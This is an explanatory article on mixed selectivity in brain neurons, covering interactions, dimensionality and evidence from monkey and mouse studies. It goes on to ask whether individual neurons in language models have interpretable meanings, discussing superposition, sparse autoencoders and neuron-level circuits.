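The usual test is an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the averages with the trial-to-trial variability. It tests for the *main effect* of each variable (for colour, the difference between red and blue averaged over both shapes) and for the interaction.

Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. If the noise has standard deviation σ and there are n trials per stimulus, the standard error is σ/√n for a main effect and 2σ/√n for the interaction. With a σ of 4 spikes and ten trials per stimulus, the test would detect a main effect of 4 spikes almost nine times in ten, but an interaction of 4 spikes only about one time in three. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect would take four times as many trials. Many nonlinear neurons will therefore look linear or pure in a short experiment.

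Researchers can also find too many interactions. With a 5% significance threshold, about 10 of every 200 neurons without an interaction will appear to have one. With enough data, even tiny interactions become significant. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports that in simulated networks of 1,000 units with random internal connections, an average of 99.9% of the units passed a test for an interaction between two task variables. Passing such a test therefore does not show that learning or evolution shaped a unit to combine the variables.

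Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. If a neuron's averages are 5, 10, 8 and 16 spikes, in the order of the table, the interaction is 3 spikes. But red doubles the response to either shape, so the interaction disappears if the researcher analyses the logarithm of the count. A neuron close to its maximum firing rate can also show an interaction because it can't fire any faster. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, note that it is still unclear how best to design experiments and analyse data to test for mixed selectivity.

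### Why nonlinear mixing helps a linear decoder

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort the four stimuli into two labelled groups. If one noiseless unit reports a and another reports b, a linear decoder can produce 14 of them. Two put all the stimuli in the same group, four sort them by colour or by shape, and eight separate one stimulus from the other three. The two it cannot produce both group red triangles with blue squares, and differ only in which group gets which label. Both require detecting "exactly one of a and b", which is the same problem as detecting an edge from two light-sensitive cells.

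Adding a unit whose response is a × b makes all 16 groupings possible. Like the third neuron in the edge example, it lets the decoder compute "exactly one of a and b", as a + b − 2ab. A unit whose response is a + b wouldn't add any groupings, because any weighted sum that includes it is also a weighted sum of a and b.

A plot of the responses with one axis per unit shows the difference. With units a and b, the four stimuli are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Adding a third unit, a × b, moves one corner out of the plane. The four points then span three dimensions, so a flat surface can separate any group of them from the rest.

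The number of dimensions that the average responses span is the *dimensionality* of the representation. A theorem proved by Thomas Cover in 1965 links it to the number of groupings. For M points in d dimensions, a linear decoder can produce at most

2 × [C(M−1, 0) + C(M−1, 1) + … + C(M−1, d)]

groupings, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. Four points give 14 in two dimensions and 16 in three. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue on these grounds that a population of highly specialised neurons has too few dimensions for a linear readout to generate many responses that depend on several variables.

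A unit whose response is a × b is still easy to describe, because it fires only for red squares. But a unit whose response is 3a − 2b + 4ab would help the decoder just as much, because the decoder can subtract the contributions of a and b. This unit responds to every stimulus except blue triangles, and changing the shape from a triangle to a square lowers its response to blue stimuli but raises its response to red ones. It has no simple name, and many neurons in the prefrontal cortex look more like this unit than like a detector of red squares.

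### Remembering sequences of objects

Rigotti and colleagues coined the term "mixed selectivity" in 2013 to describe such neurons. They analysed 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. In one version of the task, they had to recognise the sequence when they saw it again, and in the other they had to recall it by looking at the two objects in the right order. There were 12 possible sequences, so the two versions gave 24 conditions.

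The researchers could decode each variable that mattered to the monkeys (the first object, the second object and the task) from the population's responses, even after removing individual neurons' selectivity for that variable. For example, they could still decode the task after altering the responses so that no neuron's average firing differed between the two tasks.

For example, a neuron might fire four more spikes in the recognition task than in the recall task for one sequence, and four fewer for another. Averaged over the two sequences, its response does not depend on the task. But if other neurons indicate which sequence the monkey is remembering, this neuron's response indicates the task. A single weighted sum of such responses can't identify the task correctly in every condition, because its average over the sequences is the same in both tasks. It can still be correct in most conditions,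 and a decoder that also identifies the sequence can do better.

The result shows that a common way of searching for information can miss it. A researcher who tested each neuron for a main effect of the task would find none and might wrongly conclude that the area carried no information about the task.

The researchers also estimated the dimensionality of the recorded activity by counting how many ways a linear decoder could split the conditions into two groups. If every neuron had responded to the three variables separately or additively, the 24 conditions would have spanned at most seven dimensions. By Cover's formula, a linear decoder could then have produced at most 781,312 of the 16,777,216 possible splits, or less than 5%. But the dimensionality of the recorded activity was close to the maximum.

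When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality fell, although a decoder could still identify the objects they had seen. This suggests that correct performance depends on both whether the information is present and how the prefrontal cortex combines it. But this is only a correlation, and a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the fall in dimensionality.

### Mixing and noise

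The count of 16 groupings assumes noiseless units. Johnston and colleagues studied the effect of noise, using stimuli with K features that each take one of n values. In a code of order O, each neuron fires only for one combination of O feature values, and every such combination has a neuron. For colour and shape, the order-1 code has neurons for red, blue, squares and triangles. The order-2 code has neurons for red squares, red triangles, blue squares and blue triangles.

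Johnston and colleagues derived three properties of these codes:

- The number of neurons is C(K, O) × nᴼ.

- The energy used for each stimulus, measured as the sum of the squared responses, is C(K, O).

- The squared distance between the two most similar response patterns is 2 × C(K − 1, O − 1).

The ratio of squared distance to energy is therefore 2O/K, which increases with the order of the code. For colour and shape, it is 1 without mixing and 2 with it. If both codes use an energy of 16 and each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, an ideal decoder makes mistakes on about 4.5% of trials with the pure code and about 0.7% with the mixed one. With more features, the mixed codes often made orders of magnitude fewer errors.

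More mixing can require far more neurons. With six features of ten values each, the pure code needs 60 neurons, the order-2 code 1,500 and the fully mixed code a million. When a decoder reading the pure code makes a mistake, it usually gets only one feature wrong. With the fully mixed code, every wrong stimulus is equally likely, so the decoder may get all the features wrong at once. Less mixing may work better in a brain area where near misses are acceptable. The calculations assume that neurons do not share noise, but real neurons often do.

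Each neuron in these codes is easy to describe because it responds to only one combination. But a code's reliability depends on the distances between response patterns, and rotating all the patterns together leaves those distances unchanged. The rotated population is equally reliable, even though almost every neuron in it may respond to almost every stimulus, by irregular amounts, so that none has a short description.

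Some forms of mixing make decoding worse. If one unit's response is a + b and another's is a + 0.9b, they respond to a red triangle with 1 and 1, and to a blue square with 1 and 0.9. The distance between these two patterns is 0.1, compared with 1.41 if one unit responds with a and the other with b, so a little noise is enough to confuse them. A population of only a × b units is worse still, because it responds identically to three of the four stimuli.

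### Mixing and generalisation

Mixing can also make it harder for an animal to apply what it has learned to new situations. Suppose we train a decoder to tell red from blue using only squares, then test it on triangles. With units that encode a and b, the decoder works without retraining, because colour changes the responses in the same way for both shapes. With the fully mixed code, the decoder learns to compare the red-square neuron with the blue-square neuron. Both are silent for triangles, so the decoder performs at chance.

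Barak, Rigotti and Fusi studied a related trade-off in 2013 using model neurons that mixed their inputs through random connections. Similar inputs sometimes require different responses, but noisy versions of the same input require the same response. The balance between these two demands depended on the fraction of inputs each neuron responded to, and the best fraction was close to a tenth in the realistic cases they analysed.

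A population can fall between the two extremes. For example, three units could respond with a, b and 0.2ab. A decoder trained to recognise red among squares still works well on triangles, and all 16 groupings are possible. However, the groups are only about 0.1 apart for "exactly one of a and b", compared with 1 for colour, so the decoder can detect the combination reliably only when there is much less noise.

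*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and pre-frontal cortex* (Walters, 2020) summarises research in which Bernardi, Benna and colleagues found evidence of a similar compromise in monkeys. The monkeys learned which action and outcome went with each of four images, and these associations switched between two contexts. A decoder trained to identify the context from some conditions also worked on conditions left out of its training. Yet the activity had enough dimensions for a linear decoder to separate the conditions into most possible groupings. A population can therefore generalise well even if some of its neurons respond to combinations of variables.

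### A maze where neither cue is enough

Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, trained mice on a task that requires the missing grouping. A mouse ran through a virtual T-shaped maze and saw a black or white sample cue. After a delay of about a second, a test cue appeared, with a black wall on one side and a white wall on the other. The mouse earned a reward by turning towards the wall that matched the sample. After two to four months of training, mice chose correctly about 90% of the time.

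The rewarded direction depends on both the color of the sample and the side the black wall is on. If the sample is black, the mouse should turn toward the black wall. If the sample is white, it should turn away from the black wall. When all four combinations are equally common, either cue alone carries 0 bits about the rewarded direction, but together they carry 1 bit.

A neuron that fires whenever the rewarded direction is left has no main effect of either cue. It responds equally to black and white samples when averaged over the test cues, and equally to each test cue when averaged over the samples. A researcher who plotted its tuning to each cue separately would probably discard it as unresponsive.

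Kira and colleagues found neurons that responded to combinations of the remembered sample and the test cue in most of the posterior cortex, including V1. They were most common in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in spatial memory, and rarest in the posterior parietal cortex. These neurons emerged as the mice learned the task, and their activity was more informative when the mouse chose correctly than when it made a mistake.

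The drop on error trials helps to rule out the simpler explanation that the neurons only reflect which way the mouse turns. On correct trials, the mouse turns in the rewarded direction, so a neuron that only reflected the turn would look like one that combined the two cues. On error trials, the mouse always turns the other way, so we would expect such a neuron's responses to be reversed but just as informative about the rewarded direction.

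Silencing V1, the retrosplenial cortex or the posterior parietal cortex made the mice less accurate, especially during the test cue. But silencing affected all types of neurons in each area, so it doesn't show that the neurons with mixed selectivity mattered. Silencing the parietal cortex, for example, impaired performance even though such neurons were rare there.

### Do neurons fall into categories?

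Neurons in an area should each have their own blend of variables if mixing is arbitrary, but should form groups with similar responses if they are specialised. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, looked for such groups in 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The recordings covered 13,733 neurons in mice that turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen.

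They estimated how strongly each neuron depended on eight variables, including the side of the image, the mouse's choice, the reward and the movement of its whiskers. These estimates placed each neuron at a point in an eight-dimensional space, where specialised neurons would form clusters. But the clustering algorithm will divide up even a shapeless cloud of points, so they compared the clusters in each brain region with those in artificial data drawn from a single cloud with the same averages and correlations.

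In one prefrontal area, the algorithm found one group of neurons that seemed to reflect whisking and another that reflected the side of the image and the choice, but these groups were no more distinct than those in the artificial data. Only the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and part of the primary area for touch had groups that were more distinct. Clusters also appeared when the researchers pooled neurons from the whole cortex, because neurons in different regions respond to different variables.

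*Nature* published the study in 2026. Stefano Fusi, one of the senior researchers, says specialised neurons exist but are "the exceptions" (*Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Zuckerman Institute, Columbia).

Clusters also limit dimensionality. If all the neurons in a cluster respond identically, they act as one large neuron, so k clusters can't span more than k dimensions. Posani and colleagues derived a formula for the maximum dimensionality when the clusters are otherwise random:

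PRmax = M × k(1 + σ²)² / [1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²]

M is the number of conditions and σ is the spread of the neurons within each cluster. With 16 conditions and three perfectly tight clusters (σ = 0), the maximum is 2.4. If σ is 1, it rises to 6.6. So a population can have recognisable groups and still have many dimensions, as long as the neurons within each group differ enough.

PR stands for *participation ratio*, a measure of dimensionality that depends on how evenly the responses vary in different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the independent directions, then

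PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Three equal variances give a PR of 3, but variances of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give only 1.2. In the mouse recordings, PR was lowest in areas close to sensory input and higher in areas involved in cognition.

The researchers also measured *shattering dimensionality*. This is the share of all possible splits of the conditions into two equal groups that a linear decoder can learn. The coloured shapes can be split in three such ways, and a linear decoder reading units a and b can learn two of them. In almost every region of the mouse cortex, the share was about 90% or more.

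Those two results are compatible, because the four corners of a very long, thin shape can have a low PR and still be separable in every way. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, makes the more general point that dimensionality has no single definition and that the same activity can be both high- and low-dimensional.

The 90% figure is easier to reach than it sounds. The researchers first merged any conditions that a decoder could not distinguish, leaving 5 to 16 conditions depending on the region. They counted a split as learnable if the decoder was right at least 65% of the time (chance is 50%). They also point out that random connections alone can produce nearly the maximum dimensionality. A high score therefore shows that many readouts are possible, but not that the brain uses them or that learning created them.

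Other studies have found that neurons in frontal areas fall into categories. Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value, while rats made decisions that depended on smells and rewards. The neurons formed distinct groups, and each group's response profile matched a single variable, such as confidence, in a model of the rats' choices. Neurons that projected to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, carried a lasting signal of one variable, the option's overall value. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, also found categories of neurons in monkeys choosing between drinks.

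In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, neurons in both the medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex clearly departed from random mixing. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes an intermediate case in a person with tetraplegia who imagined or attempted movements. Different groups of parietal neurons represented different body parts, but within each group, neurons responded to random mixtures of body side and whether the movement was imagined or attempted.

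Some of the disagreement may be due to which neurons researchers include. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski, who co-led the mouse study, argues that researchers who lower a single electrode can overlook quieter neurons that respond to a range of stimuli. Thresholds can have a similar effect. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* looked for categories in a model network using only responses for which a single variable explained at least half of the variance, but lowered that threshold to 0.5% to study mixing in the wider population.

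The mouse study also has limits. Its model used eight variables and explained, on average, only about 16% of the variance in the neurons' activity. The task was also simple, and neurons that look unspecialised in it might separate into groups in a more demanding one. Overall, the evidence suggests that sharply defined groups are uncommon within most cortical areas, but it does not rule them out in any particular area, and the orbitofrontal results are a good reason to keep looking for them.

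### Whose variables?

A neuron's selectivity also depends on how the experimenter describes the stimuli. Suppose one unit's response is a + b and another's is a − b. Both are linearly mixed if we describe the stimuli by a and b, but pure if we describe them by their sum and difference. The same freedom to choose the description produces the feature fallacy in encoding models.

Nonlinear mixing can disappear in the same way. The neuron that combines the two cues in the maze is nonlinearly mixed with respect to those cues. If we instead describe each trial by its sample cue and its rewarded direction, that neuron is pure because it responds only to the rewarded direction, but a neuron that responds only to the test cue becomes nonlinearly mixed.

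Value raises the same problem. An option's expected value is the probability of a reward multiplied by its size, so a neuron that responds purely to value has nonlinear mixed selectivity for probability and size. Leite, Adeli and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search*, faced this when classifying 113 neurons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that controls eye movements. Monkeys searched among coloured discs for the one that gave a reward. The researchers counted a neuron as coding expected value if it combined a disc's colour with whether the monkey had already looked at that disc, because together these indicate whether the disc is worth looking at.

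On this basis, 13 neurons coded expected value and only 4 mixed the variables arbitrarily. Another 25 were specialised, 13 changed what they coded during a fixation, and 58 did not fit any category. The researchers hand-tuned the rules for sorting the neurons, so the exact proportions are uncertain. But a researcher who hadn't thought of expected value would have counted more neurons as arbitrary mixtures.

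The dimensionality of a population depends on which conditions the experimenter included but not on the names of the variables, because renaming the conditions does not move the points. Clusters can also give a reason to prefer one description over another. If most neurons in an area respond either to a + b or to a − b, the sum and difference describe that area better than a and b do. If the blends are spread evenly, there is no such reason, and it would be misleading to call a few neurons "colour neurons" because they happen to lie near the experimenter's axis.

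### What can still be said about one neuron

A researcher can still say that a mixed neuron's response depends on a variable if the claim includes the conditions. For example, the neuron may fire more for red than for blue, but only when the shape is a square. Its response still carries measurable information about colour, even if another variable makes the colour hard to read from that neuron alone.

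A name such as "colour neuron" needs stronger evidence, because it implies that other variables hardly matter. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports pure neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex, selective only for a number or only for a decision, alongside many mixed ones. But *New insights on single-neuron selectivity* notes that some apparently pure neurons may be mixed neurons that have not been tested with enough variables. The name is safer if the neuron belongs to a group that is more distinct than expected by chance, and safer still if its members also share their connections, as the value neurons that project to the striatum do.

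Even then, the name may apply to only part of the response. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that face cells in macaques first respond in a way suited to detecting a face, then switch together to a code suited to telling faces apart. One of the neurons in the superior colliculus changed just as quickly. From 25 milliseconds after the eyes landed, it carried information about whether the monkey had already looked at a disc, and it combined this with the disc's colour only later. A single spike count over the whole response would merge these stages, so the neuron would look mixed even if it carried information about only one variable at a time.

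## What single neurons mean in artificial networks

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network while it processes billions of words, and can read every connection from the weights, neither of which is possible with a brain. Even so, researchers have argued for years about whether single neurons in language models mean anything. By 2023, many had decided that single neurons usually don't. In 2026, several groups argued that these neurons usually do, partly because the groups had better tools and newer models, and partly because they judged neurons differently.

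### A neuron in a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each one. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens to this vector, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately and adds the result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

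The neurons are the hidden units of the MLPs. In many recent models, each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u. If x is the vector that reaches the MLP, the neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero, so g · x acts as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the activation is 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7. But if g · x is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is about −0.3 when u · x is 2 and 0.3 when u · x is −2.

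The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector of output weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The context determines the size and sign of a, but the neuron can add only multiples of w. Because adding w and subtracting it can have very different effects, researchers often study a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and call them its two *poles*.

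The gate is also a reason to study individual neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of them. SiLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes of the activations would change what the MLP computes. Researchers call such axes a *privileged basis*. No comparable function acts on each number in the residual stream, so one could rotate the stream's axes, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that makes the same predictions. It is therefore more reasonable to expect the 300th neuron of an MLP to mean something than to expect it of the 300th number in the residual stream.

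### Polysemantic neurons

To label a neuron, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model and read the passages that activate the neuron most. Often the passages seem to have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one such *polysemantic* neuron in a small language model, which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

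Polysemanticity differs from mixed selectivity, which is a dependence on variables that the researcher has chosen. A neuron that fired for the word "the" in mathematical prose, but not for "the" elsewhere or for other words in mathematical prose, would have nonlinear mixed selectivity for word and subject. It wouldn't be polysemantic, because one short description would cover everything it responds to. The neuron that responds to citations and Korean is polysemantic even though nobody designed an experiment with those variables.

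One possible explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two and lists other ways neurons could become polysemantic. A layer might have fewer features than neurons, but along directions that don't line up with the neurons, in which case rotating the axes would recover the features. It might represent features nonlinearly, or it might store memorised data in something like a lookup table, with no meaningful features.

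A comment on that essay adds the more mundane possibility that the researcher doesn't know the concept. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might find a unit that responds both when a gas gets warmer and when two gases mix, and call it polysemantic when it could simply be tracking entropy.

Bricken and colleagues use a single neuron to show why training might produce polysemanticity without superposition. Suppose there are four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token, and the neuron can only be on or off. If it fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among the other three. Its average loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds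 to two unrelated things. This is not superposition, because the neuron responds identically to A and B.

### Three features in two neurons

Superposition sounds impossible at first, because two neurons give only two numbers and three features would seem to need three. It works if the features rarely occur together. Suppose the activations of two neurons can be positive or negative, and the network represents three features by directions at 120 degrees to each other:

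d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read out a feature, a later stage multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in the feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The total is 1 when the activations match the feature's own direction and −0.5 when they match either of the others.

| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Totals for features 1, 2, 3 | Final readouts |
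|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is perfect when one feature is present. With two, it gives the right features at half their strength. With all three, the directions cancel and the readout is zero, as if no features were present. A weak feature can also disappear next to a strong one. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, the total for feature 2 is −0.1, which becomes zero.

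How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of three features is independently present in 1% of inputs, 99% of the inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one, compared with 43% if each is present in half of inputs.

The first neuron responds to all three features, and the second responds to features 2 and 3 with opposite signs. A researcher looking at one neuron at a time would call both polysemantic, although each of the three directions stands for one feature. Two neurons can represent only one extra feature this way, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large layer could represent far more extra features.

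Researchers dispute whether language models do this in their MLPs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, which needs compression much more because all the layers share it, whereas each layer has its own neurons. But she argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. She also cites an attempt to divide MLPs into working parts, which found fewer active parts than neurons.

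### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

The best-known polysemantic neuron came from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron could seem to stand for one clear concept in one dataset of sentences and a different concept in another. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activations.

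If superposition is the cause, researchers should look for the features' directions and ignore the neurons' axes. Bricken and colleagues did this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is on the current token. The autoencoder computes each f as a weighted sum of the activations and sets negative results to zero. Training reduces both the error in reconstructing x and the sum of the f values. Reducing the sum pushes most f values to zero, so only a few features are active for any token.

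They applied this to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Many features, such as one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences, were much easier to describe than the neurons. The features were also easier to reproduce. When the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random start, a typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for a typical neuron.

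But the number of features depended on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, there were three base64 features. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encoded ordinary text. Larger dictionaries split the features further. Bricken and colleagues suggest that small dictionaries usefully summarise a finer set of "true" features. This splitting also means that a sparse autoencoder alone can't determine what counts as one feature.

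A good description of a feature may not reveal anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge which marked tokens had really activated the feature. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. They fell nearly to chance in a control where the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

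Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Even a random network may preserve the difference between a rare word such as "serendipitous" and other words. Their results support this, because features at every depth of the random models usually responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers depended less on particular tokens.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens and others couldn't be interpreted, so the trained model looked different there. Heap and colleagues also found that trained and randomized models differed more clearly when the models were small. The same comparison would be useful for neurons, since a neuron with a good description could be responding to a pattern in the text that it would pick up without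 training.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Another drawback of sparse autoencoders is that they only approximate the original activations, leaving an error that nobody can interpret. Researchers accepted this because they believed that explanations based on neurons would involve far too many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that belief on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

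Their first task was to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". The researchers looked for a *circuit*, a small set of neurons that accounts for this difference in scores. They kept the activations of the chosen neurons and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. Then they calculated

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (score with the full model − score with nothing)

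"Nothing" means every neuron has its average activation. If the difference in scores is 4 for the full model, 0 for "nothing" and 3.8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also replaced only the circuit's own activations with averages, which should remove the difference if the circuit contains everything that matters.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which is close to the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. Earlier researchers had reached a different conclusion partly because they measured the MLP's output, which consists of weighted sums of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from the activations themselves were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the output. This fits the idea of a privileged basis, because the numbers in the output don't correspond to individual neurons. Arora and colleagues also used a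 better method for choosing which neurons to include.

A small circuit does not show that each neuron in it has only one meaning. The task compares two sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so a neuron that responds to both plural subjects and Korean text could belong to the circuit without the comparison revealing its second meaning.

In their second task, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. The top answer stayed the same only when they changed the group for the general idea of a state.

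One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 questions of this kind. By scaling its activation, the researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is good evidence of what that neuron does in such questions. The researchers chose the other 22 neurons for their descriptions, so those are a less representative sample. The researchers also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

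### The case that most neurons have one main job

Nick Cammarata made the strongest claim about neurons in October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the early evidence for superposition and now argues that researchers misread it. After preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, often with minor offshoots on related topics. About 7% do two related jobs, and roughly 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

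Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron, had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The network's size and training data stayed the same.

Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the main cause of polysemanticity, we might expect the smaller networks to combine more unrelated things in each neuron instead. This result is fairly good evidence against superposition as the main cause in InceptionV1, but language models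 could differ.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically on another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier parts of the model drove a neuron and which later parts used its output, then grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

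AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- Detection: a language model used the description to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

- Simulation: a language model estimated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these estimates in place of a neuron that the researchers had switched off repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

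- Input synthesis: a language model used the description to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is easier than it sounds, because random passages are seldom close to the neuron's topic. A passage about Wyoming would be a harder test of the description "Colorado". The same accuracy would also be less useful in ordinary text, where most neurons rarely fire strongly. If a neuron fires in one passage in a hundred and the judge misclassifies 5% of each kind of passage, only about 16% of the passages it picks will activate the neuron.

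Input synthesis is one-sided in the same way as Lad and colleagues' test of descriptions of monkey neurons. Simulation is the most convincing of the three tests because the estimated activations have to work in place of the neuron's real ones in the model, but the test covers only strong activations.

These results look very different from those of 2023, when 1.7% of neurons had good explanations. Some of the difference probably comes from better tools, and some may come from the models themselves. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons, which GPT-2 lacks, may let a model keep more features without making its activations less sparse. The standards also differ. The earlier researchers counted an explanation as good if it accounted for more than half the variance in a neuron's activations, while Cammarata's estimate allows for related offshoots and depends mostly on strong activations.

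### How much weak activations matter

Suppose a neuron has 30 activations of strength 10, all in passages about the *Titanic*, and 970 activations of strength 1, 300 of them also in passages about the *Titanic*. The label "Titanic" fits 100% of the strong activations but only 33% of all activations, or 47% if we weight each activation by its strength. Someone could therefore present this neuron as either clean or polysemantic, depending on the measure.

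Cammarata acknowledges that the threshold greatly affects the estimate. A real *Titanic* neuron also activates weakly for other voyages and for technology of the period, such as steam engines. Cammarata thinks weak activations are usually for related topics rather than arbitrary ones.

Ignoring weak activations is easier to justify if the model can do without them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

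That figure comes from one model and leaves out one of its MLPs, a shared expert that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, points out that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule once the shared expert is included. If all the active neurons are ranked together instead, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

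The reply also reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. The share falls as models get bigger. In the Gemma 3 family, it drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs still rises steeply. The same happens in the other three families of ordinary, or dense, models:

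| Family | Size in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with the claim that each neuron has one main job, since a larger model could use more neurons with one job each. They are also consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons, because those circuits explain one difference, such as that between "is" and "are", while everything else stays at its average. Predicting ordinary text about as well as the full model takes far more neurons, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand a prediction by reading a list of active ones.

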